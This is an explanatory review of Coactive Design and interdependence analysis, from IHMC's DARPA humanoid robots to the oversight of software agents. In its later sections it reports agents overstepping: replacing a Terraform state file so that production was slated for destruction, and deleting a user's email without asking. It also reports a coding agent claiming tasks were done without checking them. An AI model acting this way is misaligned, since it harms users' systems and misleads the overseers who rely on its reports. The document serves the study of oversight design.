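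The team analysed two subtasks, walking up to an object and opening a door. Unlike the original table, their charts place the operator's activities beside those of the robot and its interface, and use arrows to show which activity depends on which. The colours show how well each item works, and red now means that a function is missing or never works.

The chart for walking up to an object had two red items. The operator had no preview of the whole robot at its destination, which would have revealed a collision with a table, and no tool for checking whether the robot could reach the object from there. So the operator had to estimate a good position from a noisy point cloud, send the robot there and adjust afterwards. A bad estimate could make the robot bump into something and fall.

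The door was harder. The robot located the handle from a printed marker, but Calvert and colleagues had trouble measuring the exact distance between marker and handle. The robot's video wasn't good enough to make up for this, so the operator had to stand nearby and look at the door directly.

The operator then adjusted the planned motion of the hand and judged whether it would release the latch. The chart rates this judgement orange because the operator couldn't know whether the motion would work. A preview can show where the hand will go, but not how a stiff latch will respond. If the attempt failed, the operator could change the motion and try again. Unlike an operator in another building, they could first walk up to the door and push on the lever and the robot's hand to feel the forces involved.

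The operator did this slow work only once per behaviour. In one timed session, the operator took 33 minutes to create a sequence for pushing a door open and walking through it. Nadia then repeated it in 35 seconds with no intervention after the initial command. Giving the help in advance saves a lot of time if the next door is similar, but it leaves the robot to deal with any differences.

### Controls that survive a lost connection

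To handle such differences, the laboratory had the robot do some of the checks that only the operator could do in 2013. Calvert, Penco and colleagues (2024), in *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals*, replaced the simple list with a tree of actions. The software checks whether each action is feasible before starting it and whether it succeeded afterwards. If an action failed, a higher part of the tree can repeat it or switch to another strategy. In an April 2024 demonstration that Calvert describes, a person kept interfering while the robot, Nadia, tried to pull a door open. Nadia retried five times and got through.

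The 2024 system also lets actions overlap, so the robot can move an arm while it walks. This makes the robot faster, but probably leaves fewer moments when the whole robot is still and an operator can safely step in.

During the original competition, the scripts ran from the operator's interface. In the newest version, which Calvert, Penco and colleagues (2026) describe in an article with the same title as the dissertation, the robot itself keeps track of where it is in the task. The operator can still use the interface to inspect, edit, pause and start a behaviour or run it one step at a time, but the task can continue without the interface.

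If the interface crashes or the connection deteriorates, the robot can still carry on or stop in a controlled way. Whoever wrote the behaviour decides in advance which it does. When the operator reconnects, they can inspect and resume the same task without reconstructing what the robot had already done.

The robot and the operator each need an up-to-date copy of the behaviour, so the system synchronises the copies 30 times a second. Both can edit the same item at once. For example, the robot may update the position of a planned footstep because a door has moved, while the operator is changing where that footstep should be relative to the door. If the two edits conflict, the system keeps the one with the later timestamp. This simple rule keeps both copies the same, but it may discard the better edit.

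Calvert and colleagues tested the system mainly on a newer humanoid called Alex, which went through a push door in 34 seconds. Calvert reported that Alex approached and opened a push door 11 times in a row and a pull door 12 times in a row. An expert operator could create a new door behaviour, from an empty list to the first fully autonomous success, in under two hours of active work.

These results are good for a humanoid robot, but the repeated trials covered only approaching and opening the door. They left out walking through the doorway, which is a difficult part of the task. When Nadia attempted three doors in a row in July 2024, it walked through the first two and fell after opening the third.

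## How strong is the evidence that the method helps?

The best-known evidence for Coactive Design is the competition record of IHMC, the team that developed it. Twenty-six teams qualified for the virtual round in June 2013, and IHMC won with 52 of 60 possible points. The runner-up, a team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, scored 39 (DARPA, 2013).

With a physical Atlas, IHMC came second in the Trials later that year and again in the 2015 Finals, where each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks and could try on two days. On the first day, IHMC's robot fell on the cinder blocks and on the stairs, and scored seven points out of eight. On the second day, it completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Zach (2016) notes in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design* that the winning team earned the same number of points and placed higher only because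 it was faster.

This record makes it hard to argue that keeping an operator closely involved makes a robot perform worse. But the ranking compares whole teams, which differed in much more than their design method.

### What a ranking can't separate

Twenty of IHMC's 52 points in the virtual round came from the walking task, where the team scored the maximum in all five runs. The operators chose the footsteps using the coloured risk display, so the interface contributed to the score. But the robot had to keep its balance without their help, and a team with the same display but worse walking software would have had more falls.

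The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) also trained its operators hard. Anyone on the team could try out, but candidates had to run their task many times and reliably score all four points. They had to repeat the test whenever the software changed. The team built extra practice courses with mud pits, steeper hills and a rearranged hose table.

In the Finals, one person controlled the robot, a co-pilot called out reminders from a checklist, and two strategists planned the run. One strategist was Matthew Johnson, the lead author of *Coactive Design*, and few users of other systems could expect to have the designer's help during a task.

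Luck also matters when each team gets only two attempts, and the same team with the same design could easily have done worse. IHMC put its success rate at above 80% for every task. If the rate were exactly 80% and failures were independent, the robot would complete all eight tasks in a single attempt only 17% of the time, and both attempts would include a failure 69% of the time. Even at 90% per task, both attempts would include a failure about 32% of the time.

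The ranking may also understate how good IHMC's design was. Zach attributes the winner's faster time to a creative way of avoiding the difficulties of a two-legged robot, which has little to do with how operators and robots share work.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, who developed the method, recognise that results alone can hide differences between systems. *RT4T* describes two hypothetical robots that both finish a course in five minutes. One has half the top speed of the other, but the faster one lost time through bad navigation choices. The finishing times show neither fact, so researchers also need to measure what each system could do beforehand and what it did along the way.

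### Operator errors and the two-button interface

The Finals also produced evidence against giving operators so much to do. For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected voluntary self-reports from the teams and reviewed the videos. They found that operators on all of the top six teams made major errors, which led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues had competed with an Atlas and had expected the robots to be the main problem, but they came to think the operators were. They also credit the operators with the robots' good performance.

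IHMC's fall on the cinder blocks fits this finding. Atlas could easily run out of ankle movement when stepping forward and down, so IHMC normally made it lean forward and stand taller for such steps. This time the crew didn't realise the step needed those adjustments, so the ankle reached its limit and the robot fell backwards. The fall on the stairs had several causes, including haste and a programming bug.

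An interface built with Coactive Design therefore didn't prevent a serious operator error. The first fall arguably reflects missing observability, since the crew needed a warning about that step before the robot took it. The co-pilot's checklist came partly from mistakes in earlier practice runs, which is a good way to avoid repeating errors but not to discover new ones.

Atkeson and colleagues want interfaces with no typing, no check boxes, and as little information and as few options as possible. They suggest that operators might do best with just two buttons, a green one to start the robot and a far bigger red one to stop it.

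Taken literally, this remark would rule out most of what IHMC built. A stop button lets an operator interrupt the robot but not redirect it, and three of IHMC's five hose runs would have failed without direct control of the joints. Atkeson and colleagues also report that operators across the teams wanted to control their robots at many levels, from single joints to whole tasks, and to switch quickly between them, which two buttons can't provide. The remark works better as a warning about clutter, which is consistent with Coactive Design's call for sufficient information rather than the maximum.

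IHMC's own robot does provide good evidence for stopping early. Its software estimated when the robot was about to push itself over, for example while pressing a drill against a wall, and then froze it. This gave the remote operator enough time to intervene and saved the robot from several falls. IHMC had rated the operator as almost no help with balance because of the network delay. Freezing the robot changes that rating, at least when the robot is standing still. The ratings in a table of who could help can therefore be wrong because nobody has thought of the right mechanism yet.

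Atkeson and colleagues found the teams surprisingly similar, particularly the top Atlas teams, which makes the ranking even harder to interpret. Operators pointed out objects, the robots planned their own walking and kept their balance, and the operators could correct the footsteps. IHMC had reached much the same division of work through its interdependence analysis table. This suggests that the table leads to sensible designs, but also that experienced roboticists can find them without it.

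*Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials* (Yanco et al., 2015) linked better performance to more automation and fewer operators. This doesn't count against Coactive Design, because the method doesn't call for less automation or more people. IHMC automated balance completely and later automated whole behaviours, which the operator could still correct. Adding operators also adds relationships to manage, so a smaller crew may well be easier to support.

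The link between automation and performance also comes from comparing teams, so it has the same weakness as the ranking. A team with good engineers and plenty of time may automate more, need fewer operators and perform better, even if the automation doesn't cause all of the improvement. The findings from the Trials favour automating another step next, whereas under Coactive Design the designers would first check whether a person could do that step more reliably with a better display.

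### Experiments with coloured blocks

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) ran a controlled experiment with 24 students at Delft University of Technology, keeping the machine and the training the same while changing how student and machine worked together. Each student played a simple game with a computer-controlled partner, collecting coloured blocks from nine rooms and delivering them in a set order. The players couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in its current room. The partner made no mistakes, but it reported only that it had completed a command.

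Every student played under four conditions:

| Condition | What the student told the partner | What the partner decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each basic action, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Short sequences of actions | Nothing |
| 3 | Which colour to find or deliver | Which room to search |
| 4 | To achieve the goal | Everything, including which block to fetch |

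As the partner did more by itself, the students found it less demanding to work with but had less idea of what it was doing and would do next. On the Friedman test, which compares rankings, the statistic was 34.2 for workload and 49.7 for awareness, both well above the significance threshold of 7.8.

Coordination was worst in the fourth condition. The players sometimes carried blocks of the same colour, which wasted effort, and the partner blocked the student's way into a room far more often than in the other conditions. Players lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them in this condition. Fifteen of the 24 students thought the team performed best in the third condition, and only four chose the fourth.

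The results for speed are much weaker. The differences in completion time were not significant (p = 0.20), so differences at least this large would turn up about one time in five even if the conditions had no effect. Johnson and colleagues suggest that times varied too much between runs, by about 160 seconds, to reveal a penalty of perhaps 30 seconds for duplicated work. They add that 83% of the students (about 20) were not at their fastest in the fourth condition, but chance alone would give 18, because there were four conditions. In *RT4T*, they say that performance turned downwards in time as well as in errors and user rankings, but the timing data don't support the claim about time.

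The experiment's bigger limitation is that it demonstrated a problem Coactive Design is supposed to solve without testing the solution. The researchers deliberately gave the student no real support for interdependence in any of the four conditions. A fifth condition, in which the fully autonomous partner announced which block it was about to fetch, would have come much closer to testing the method. It might have kept the low workload of the fourth condition without the duplicated effort.

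*RT4T* also describes a second experiment, in which twelve people worked in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. They could finish the task without telling each other where the blocks were or when they had picked one up, but such messages typically made up about 60% of what they said. That share grew when the order of the blocks made the players depend on each other more, and progress updates then became the most common kind of message. People evidently think this optional help is worth the effort. The experiment doesn't establish how much it improved their results, and a team can also talk too much.

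### Cooperation in a cooking game

Researchers can now count some kinds of interdependence directly. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, developed a measure and tried it in Overcooked, a game where two players cook and deliver onion soup. They describe each action *a* by its preconditions, pre(*a*), which must be true before a player can take it, and its additions, add(*a*), which become true afterwards. Two actions by different players are interdependent when

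add(*a*) ⊆ pre(*b*),

where *a* is the earlier action and *b* the later one. In words, everything that the first action makes true is something that the second action needs. If one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, that counts as one interdependence.

Not every handover is useful, so Biswas and colleagues call one *constructive* only if it meets two further conditions. The object must eventually contribute to the goal, for example as part of a delivered soup. The players must also not just pass it back and forth, so that one of them gets back the same onion in the same state.

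One study paired people with four AI players, trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, in two kitchens. In one kitchen, neither player could make soup alone (roughly hard interdependence). In the other, either player could, so cooperation was optional (roughly soft interdependence). The final sample was 31 university students.

In the kitchen that required cooperation, teams with higher scores also had more constructive interdependence (a correlation of 0.81). In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the correlation was only 0.19. People still tried to cooperate there, for instance by leaving onions on the counter, but the AI players failed to act on between 70% and 98% of these attempts, compared with roughly 40% in the first kitchen. A designer who looked only at the score could easily miss that an AI player was ignoring its partner.

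This supports the advice in *RT4T* to measure more than the final result, but it doesn't establish that more cooperation is better. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues gave the AI players an extra reward for constructive interdependence during training. The players cooperated more, but their task scores stayed about the same. Passing onions across the counter may add nothing if two cooks can each make soup well alone.

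The measure also leaves out much of what an operator does. It counts actions that set up other actions, so it would count a person handing over an onion but not a person watching closely and correctly deciding not to interfere. Nobody used an interdependence analysis table to design the AI players, so the results don't directly show whether the table helps designers.

### Use by the Marine Corps

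The method is of limited use if it works only for the people who invented it. Zach, then a captain in the US Marine Corps, applied it to Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC), an experimental project to team Marines with air and ground robots for scouting. He chose Coactive Design because of IHMC's success in the competitions, so that choice isn't separate evidence that the method works.

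Zach followed the six steps that Marines already use to plan and carry out a mission, and filled in about two dozen tables for Marines, aircraft and ground vehicles. This produced some specific requirements. For example, a Marine might casually move the edge of a search area by a few millimetres on a tablet, which could add three hours, two passes and a refuelling stop to the aircraft's search. Zach therefore wanted the display to show how long the search would take while the Marine was still adjusting the boundary.

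That is a useful idea, and it came from somebody outside the original team. But his thesis ends with a list of requirements and does not test a finished system, so it doesn't show whether Marines with this display would plan better searches, or whether an experienced designer would have thought of the idea anyway.

Researchers at Delft have also extended the analysis to trust between people and machines. Their work is not entirely independent, because the original article by Johnson and colleagues had six authors, two of whom worked at Delft.

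### Time, expertise and subjective ratings

The most obvious criticism is that the analysis takes a lot of time, as Zach's two dozen tables show. He says its full benefits come only with long-term investment, and he recommends that departing designers overlap with their replacements so that the project doesn't lose momentum. He defends the time spent by drawing on Johnson's account of the competition to argue that the analysis also helps a team decide what not to build. Zach writes that IHMC saved a lot of time and money by not investing in complex perception and planning, and that UTACC could do the same. That is plausible, but neither team recorded how long the analysis took or what it would have built otherwise.

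The method also needs people who know the work well. Zach relied on his experience as an infantry officer to judge what Marines would need, and left the control algorithms to the project's engineers. A designer with only one kind of knowledge might misjudge the parts of the table that require the other. Most design methods have this problem, but here a wrongly coloured cell looks as authoritative as a correct one, so mistakes are easy to overlook.

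The colours are the hardest part to defend because they depend on the designers' judgement. *RT4T* partly addresses this by proposing things a team could measure before the work begins, such as how many ways it can sense an obstacle and how accurately. Measured accuracy would be a better basis for a yellow cell than a designer's impression. However, Johnson and colleagues present these measures as an early categorisation that needs refining, and someone still has to decide which capacities to list.

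A fairer test of the method would give several groups of designers the same machine, task and amount of time. Half the groups would use interdependence analysis and half would use an ordinary task analysis. Operators who had designed none of the systems would then try both kinds. This experiment would be expensive with humanoid robots, which is probably one reason researchers have relied on competitions instead.

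## Which lessons from robots hold for software agents, and which do not?

An experiment comparing design methods would be much cheaper with software agents than with humanoid robots, but interdependence analysis would first have to be suitable for them. Matthew Johnson, the method's lead author, uses "robot", "AI" and "agent" fairly interchangeably in a slide presentation on Coactive Design because the approach "works the same in any case". Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), however, argue in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that ideas taken from predictable machines and from human teams systematically misdescribe generative AI, which outperforms people on some tasks and fails on others for reasons that are hard to see.

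The answer depends on which assumption about the machine is at stake.

### Listing steps before the agent has planned them

IHMC could list the steps for picking up a hose long before the competition, even though DARPA kept the hose's position secret. A software agent often chooses its steps as it works. A table for Grigorev's clean-up would probably have had a row for deleting duplicates one by one, but none for "terraform destroy", because the agent proposed that command only when the first method went badly.

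Designers usually know which tools the agent has. *AgentFlow* (2026) presents a way to extract such information from an agent's code. The analysis can map which tools and resources each agent can reach and where a person or a policy has to approve an action, but it can't predict the exact sequence of calls.

The rows can therefore be kinds of action instead of steps. "Run a command" is too coarse, since it covers both listing a folder's contents and deleting a database. It makes more sense to sort actions by effect, such as reading data, editing files that have a backup, changing a live system or contacting outsiders. The harness must then match each command to a row, which is difficult when the agent writes a script that does several of these things.

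The rows can also include conditions. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) extends the original table and discusses a kitchen robot that may hold a knife only when nobody is nearby. It suggests making "holding a knife when a human is around" a separate task. Likewise, "delete everything on Terraform's list" needs one row for a list of duplicates and another for a list that includes production. The agent could do the first alone, but someone or something must still notice when the second applies.

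Once the agent has a plan, the harness can match each step to a row in the interdependence analysis table and flag the risky steps. It must repeat this whenever the agent changes its method, even if the goal stays the same. Microsoft's *Human Agent Framework* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, with an explicit, inspectable model of the work that can reorganise as goals change. Work that branches may need more than a simple list. *AdaLens* (2026) describes an interface with three coordinated views for long data analyses, because an analyst who inspects results one after another can lose track of how the lines of inquiry relate.

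### Rating a language model

A robot arm that can lift 50 pounds can do so however the operator phrases the request, but a language model's performance can depend on the wording and on what else is in its record. The same request can also produce different output each time. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues) gives this variability as one reason it is hard to tell users what an agent can do.

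A new model can also change which help is worth providing. *PublicAgent* (2025) reports the effect of removing one agent at a time from a system of specialised agents that analyse public data. With one strong model, no single agent was disproportionately important. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B depended mainly on the agents for analysis and report writing, and the complete system beat the version without the analysis agent in 76–100% of comparisons, depending on the measure. These models are now old, and the helpers were agents rather than people, but a table rated for one model could easily put help in the wrong place for another.

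Designers should therefore tie each rating to a model version, a set of instructions and a set of tools, and re-rate the table after every model update. Doing this properly takes a lot of testing, so it seems sensible to start with the rows where a mistake would be hardest to reverse. If an agent completes a step in 300 test runs without a failure, designers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. If they split those runs evenly among ten wordings, the 1% limit applies only to the mixture. For any one wording, 30 clean runs only rule out failure rates above roughly 10%. These estimates assume that the tests resemble real use.

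The person's ratings can change too. A better model may write code that its supervisor can no longer check, which would change the supervisor's rating as a supporter from yellow to red even though the supervisor is as skilled as before.

### Keeping up with the agent

IHMC's operators had time to pause their scripts and look at the robot's grip. If a software agent took an action every 10 seconds and a person needed 30 seconds to check each one, checking one hour of the agent's work would take three hours.

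IHMC left balance to the robot for a similar reason, and designers can apply the same reasoning to software by adding a column for time. A person can help only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(respond) < *t*(effect),

where *t*(effect) is the time left before the action takes effect. If the left side is larger, the supporter's cell should be red, even if the person knows exactly what to do. Designers should also use realistic times. Somebody supervising four agents may be red in a row where an undistracted expert would be yellow.

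Software has an advantage over robots because a harness can hold a command for as long as the person needs, whereas a robot's fall can't be paused. But holding a command doesn't make it easier to understand. Wang, Yang and colleagues report in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that coding agents' successful patches are consistently longer than the reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They also note that tests may not save any effort if the agent wrote them along with the code, because the person then has to check the tests too.

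### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping a robot mid-movement can make it fall or, as with IHMC's Atlas, prevent a fall. A software agent is easier to stop between two tool calls, because the harness can withhold the next command without causing a fall.

The trouble comes from what the agent has already done. It may have changed a function but not the other files that use it, and colleagues may keep working with the inconsistent code. Some actions also continue after the agent's program has ended, such as a cloud provider deleting servers. An operator can usually see that a robot has frozen with one foot in the air, but half-finished changes like those from Grigorev's cancelled build are harder to spot.

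The robotics lesson holds if designers consider stopping separately for each kind of action. The interdependence analysis table needs a column showing what remains if the agent stops before, during or after the action, and who can fix it. This column shows where designers will need to work out how to undo partial work, which is a separate design problem.

### When the machine doesn't cooperate

The original table has no colour for a party that can do a step but doesn't, because its colours describe only whether the party *can*. Yue's agent was presumably able to ask before deleting an email, so it would have been green for that step, but it deleted her email without asking.

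Coactive Design comes from a tradition that assumes cooperation. According to *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (Stefik, 2024), Bradshaw, Gary Klein and others argued in a 2004 article that team members need a "Basic Compact", an agreement to work together and to repair mistaken beliefs when anyone detects them. The parties have to keep renewing this agreement. A trained model may not keep to it. The model may ignore a new instruction, and its written reasoning may not reveal why it acted as it did. An agent that loses track of an instruction can do as much damage as one that deliberately disregards it.

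Centeio Jorge and colleagues partly fix this with a table that has three yes-or-no questions for each possible performer: can the performer do the task, will they do it, and do outside factors such as permissions allow it? A performer is feasible only if all three answers are yes. In their example of making fries, the person can peel potatoes but doesn't want to do it alone, so the table rules that out but allows the person and the machine to peel them together.

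Five people tried the final version, two of them firefighters whose department uses a robot. The group found the table useful for planning but had trouble telling the roles apart. One member wouldn't use it in rapidly changing situations, which is a serious limitation for software agents. Two wanted answers other than yes or no.

Software designers would want them too, since an agent that follows a rule 95% of the time fits neither answer. To fill in the "will" column, they have to measure how often the agent follows the rule in tests, because they can't just ask it, as they might ask a person about peeling potatoes. For dangerous actions, they have to assume that the agent sometimes won't follow the rule, so the controls must work without its cooperation. For example, the harness should block a destroy command until the person approves it, because instructing the agent to ask first isn't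 enough. The list of what the command will delete should come from Terraform, not from the agent's summary.

Another response is to stop treating the machine as a teammate. Stefik cites Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who suggested treating robots as tools if they can't have the properties that teammates need. Interdependence analysis can still apply, because people also have to observe, predict and direct their tools, but designers can't expect a tool to meet a teammate's obligations.

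### The 2026 guidelines for teams with language models

Catholijn Jonker, who co-wrote both *Coactive Design* and the extended table, has since worked on guidelines for language-model agents. Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, began with a workshop in which 15 experts watched a video of Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on websites, and worked out what a version better suited to teamwork would need. The researchers then took 481 recommendations, many overlapping, from 93 empirical papers on people working with language models. They condensed the workshop results and the recommendations into 27 guidelines, and reduced these to 24 after a study with ten more experts.

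The guidelines address four parties. For instance, the agent should keep its communication focused on actions, the person should use prompts to verify output, the team's designer should make agents modular, and the organisation should provide training and audit its teams. Several guidelines concern work in progress: breaking down the task together, sharing the initiative on interdependent tasks, making execution transparent, and correcting agents that stray from the team's goals. Another recommends accommodating system updates, which fits the case for re-rating the table.

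A draft guideline recommended giving people explanations to help them verify output. Some experts worried that explanations could lead people to rely too much on the agent, so the researchers changed "explanations" to "information". This revision is directly relevant to Grigorev's case because he had explanations but not the information to help him verify the output.

The evidence for the guidelines is limited. Ten evaluators considered how the guidelines might prevent imagined failures of coding, legal, health and travel assistants. The researchers discarded one evaluator's answers because their quality had dropped. Nobody built and tested a system using the guidelines, and all 25 experts worked at academic institutions. The evaluators considered every guideline relevant to the coding and legal assistants, but had doubts about the health and travel assistants. One asked who the team would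 be when a customer uses a travel assistant.

The guidelines also can't replace a table, because they apply to a team as a whole. "Transparent execution", for example, doesn't specify what the person needs to see at a particular step. None of the 24 guideline titles mentions stopping an agent. Yurrita and colleagues also assume that the model can follow the guidelines addressed to it. General rules can also be too broad. One workshop participant wanted a safeguard against the agent modifying files, which is reasonable for an agent that orders groceries, but a coding agent has to modify files to do its work.

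### Assignments, control points and other frameworks

*Facilitating Trustworthy Human-Agent Collaboration in LLM-based Multi-Agent System oriented Software Engineering* (Ronanki, 2025) starts by dividing tasks with a RACI matrix, a management tool that marks who is *responsible* for doing a task, who is *accountable* for the result, whom to *consult* and whom to keep *informed*. An example assigns roles in six planning tasks to three people and three language-model agents. When the team describes a product's features, one agent writes the descriptions, another advises it and a business analyst is accountable for the result. The proposal allows an agent to be responsible for a task only if a person is accountable for it.

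Unlike the interdependence table, the matrix shows who is accountable for a bad result. That person validates the outcome before the task counts as complete, but by then the agent may already have deleted a database. The matrix also doesn't show whether the person can follow the agent's work or correct it. Ronanki had not yet tested the framework, and one of the three agents in the example was hypothetical.

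Wang and colleagues start from four qualities of the interaction: whether the agent understands the task as the user means it, whether the user can steer it, whether the user can verify its output, and whether it improves with experience. They define steerability at *control points*, places where the agent exposes a choice to the user:

*S* = E[sim(*τ*′, *τ*ᵤ)].

Here *τ*′ is the series of actions the agent takes after the user intervenes, *τ*ᵤ is the series it should have taken, and sim measures how similar they are. *S* is the average similarity over many interventions. Because *S* is a number rather than a colour, designers can compare it between model versions. But if sim only counted matching actions, the average could hide a serious mistake: an agent that got 49 of 50 actions right and deleted the database in the other would score 98%. Designers could use the table to decide where control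 points belong and a measure like *S* to test whether they work, provided the measure gives extra weight to serious mistakes.

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, want designers to specify whether people are supervising agents, delegating to them, cooperating with them or coordinating with them. They also want designers to specify whether feedback comes before, during or after the task, and whether it covers the whole task or one segment. These distinctions are useful, but a single label won't fit a whole run. For example, Grigorev delegated the move to the agent, supervised the clean-up, and then supplied a file that the agent needed.

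Bansal and colleagues list twelve communication challenges, which could serve as a checklist for the observability requirements. One is to tell the user about side effects and changes to the environment, such as a replaced state file.

Nobody appears to have published an interdependence analysis table for a language-model agent. Two searches of preprints and three of the wider web found none, and the closest match was Ronanki's matrix. Companies may have unpublished tables.

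The research institute SRI uses language models to help design human-machine teams automatically. In SRI's *Designing better human-machine teams*, Aswin Raghavan warns that approaches based only on language models tend to do poorly on observability and directability, so SRI constrains the models with a shared "doctrine". Raghavan is describing SRI's own system, but the warning is a good reason to supervise any language model that fills in the table.

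## What should a software agent show the person overseeing it?

A software agent can show what it has done, the current state of the work, why it is acting and what it plans to do next. When Grigorev agreed to the destroy command, he knew what the agent planned to do and why, but not what it had done to the state file or what was now on Terraform's list.

Each kind of information helps with a different steering decision, and each can mislead:

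| What the person sees | Decision it supports | How to produce it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | What to keep, undo or repeat | The harness logs each tool call with its result | The important call gets lost among routine ones, or a failed call looks like a finished one |
| The present state of the work | Whether to continue, stop or accept the result | The harness reads files, runs tests and queries live systems | One symptom can have many causes, and a reading goes out of date |
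| Why the agent is acting | Whether to correct a single step or the agent's understanding of the task | The model writes out its reasoning or an explanation | The text can leave out what led to the action |
| What the agent intends next | Whether to approve, change or block an action | The model writes a plan, or a tool lists a command's effects in advance | The agent departs from the plan, or the situation changes before it acts |

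### Finding the important action in a long record

The record of actions is the easiest of these to produce, because every tool call passes through the harness, but it is much harder to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions. An interface designed to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy, according to a summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). That could be harmful if people check less when they feel more confident.

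Another display did better in a simpler test. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a diagram of linked actions and marks the failed ones in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about real runs, such as where an error was or what had caused it. They saw five of the runs as diagrams and five as an ordinary text log. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagrams, in 44 seconds on average, and 76% with the log, in about 100 seconds. But the researchers had already chosen which part of the run to ask about and what to ask, whereas somebody overseeing an agent first has to suspect that something is wrong.

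Red marks also don't show which failures matter. One VibeTrace user had asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the results as a web page, but the agent never produced the page. The diagram showed three failures. In one, a search tool rejected a request, which was harmless because later searches worked. The other two happened because the agent had no tool for writing files, so repeating the failed commands would have been useless until the user gave it one.

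An agent's most dangerous action may not cause an error. Grigorev's agent replaced the state file without one, so a display that flags only errors would not have flagged the replacement. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a test for decisions of this kind, built from real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. A monitoring program gets the record without the objection and has to find the decision that the user should have confirmed. In one example, an agent cleaning up a session deletes saved data that the user may need.

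The format of the correct answer in this test would suit an inspection point: the decision, its effect, the choice the person has to confirm, and the smallest sufficient set of evidence from the record. For the state file, the screen might read: "The agent is about to replace the current state file with the archived one. Terraform's list will then include the live platform. Replace the file, or only compare it?" The evidence would be the copy command and the two versions of the list. Grigorev could have read that in a few seconds, even while busy with something else.

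### When the person sees only the result

An overseer might skip the record and judge only the result. Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, tested how well this works. A coding agent wrote programs that built a scene in the 3D graphics program Blender, with a house, two or three trees and one or two cars. A person saw the rendered picture but not the code, and told the agent what was wrong. A run succeeded if all the objects were present, stood on the ground, didn't collide and had plausible sizes.

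Wang and Wang ran an agent 30 times, in three groups of ten, giving each group more detailed instructions than the last. No run succeeded. The agent regularly met three of the four criteria, but in every run it failed the fourth, which was to avoid collisions.

The person could see the problem in the picture but not its cause. The most detailed instructions had the agent check each new object for collisions against everything in the scene, including the ground. Every tree and car touches the ground, so the program rejected every position until it ran out of time, and the trees and cars were missing from the picture. When the person pointed this out, the agent rewrote the placement code but left the house out of the collision check. The trees and cars now appeared, but some objects overlapped. When the person pointed out the overlap, the agent put everything back into the check, and the original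 failure returned.

Both of the person's comments were correct, but they didn't help because many different faults in the code can produce the same picture. The person needed to tell the agent to ignore the ground, but couldn't have worked that out from the picture.

In a fourth group, Wang and Wang gave the agent that instruction, and all three tests reached a successful scene within three rounds of feedback. The agent could evidently write the code once it had the right diagnosis. This is weaker evidence that a better display would have helped, because a person would still have had to work out the diagnosis from the display. The comparison was also slightly uneven, since the first three groups stopped after two rounds, and the study used only one evaluator, one task and one family of models.

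Still, Wang and Wang's suggested remedy seems right. Designers can show something between the finished picture and the full code, such as how often the program retried a position and whether it timed out. A line like "200 positions tried, all collided with: ground" would have pointed to the cause without the person having to read any code.

Letting the agent judge its own picture is less promising. *VibePrevisBench* (2026) tested newer agents on Blender scenes and found their self-assessments unreliable. The agents had more trouble understanding images and videos than building the scenes. The larger GPT-6 Astra cost about five times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored at most 1.7 points higher on any kind of input. To detect something like a collision, it makes more sense to have ordinary software compare the objects' positions in the scene file.

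### Claims of completion and the evidence for them

Agents also report on their own progress, for instance by ticking off items on a to-do list. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) propose treating every such report as a claim and separately storing the evidence for it, which is made up of events that software can observe, such as a successful edit or a test run. A task becomes "verified" only when a check has passed since the last edit. If the agent edits the work again, the task goes back to being merely claimed, and if a check fails, the claim becomes "contested".

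Khan and K S ran a prototype on 45 real sessions with the Copilot coding agent, all from one developer at Intel. The agent edited code in response to 893 of the developer's messages. For each of these, a program looked for any kind of check after the last edit. It counted informal checks, such as running the edited code or opening the page in a browser, as well as formal tests, which made up only 4.5% of the checks.

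The program labelled 25.1% of the 893 cases as unchecked. The first author then inspected 30 cases with each label, and found that 25 of the "unchecked" labels were right and one of the "checked" labels was wrong. Correcting for both kinds of mistake gives

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234.

The agent handed back changed code without checking it about 23% of the time (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%). The to-do lists were worse. Of the 322 items that the agent marked as completed after editing, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark. Of the 3,548 edits that the agent requested, 40 (1.1%) never succeeded, so a display that logged edits when the agent requested them would have shown changes that didn't exist.

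The 57.8% of the agent's claims that were unchecked weren't necessarily false, since the code may work and the developer may have tested some of it by hand. But the prototype detected only that a check had run, not whether it had passed, so some of the "checked" work may have been broken. The rates could also be quite different for other developers and products. Even so, a person who sees a tick on the screen should at least be able to tell whether it came from the agent or from a passing test.

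What the agent shows matters most when the person overseeing it has been away. The developer returned 195 times to a session that had been inactive for more than 30 minutes, typically for about two and a half hours. A short list of what is verified, unverified and contested is probably more useful at that point than the record of every action.

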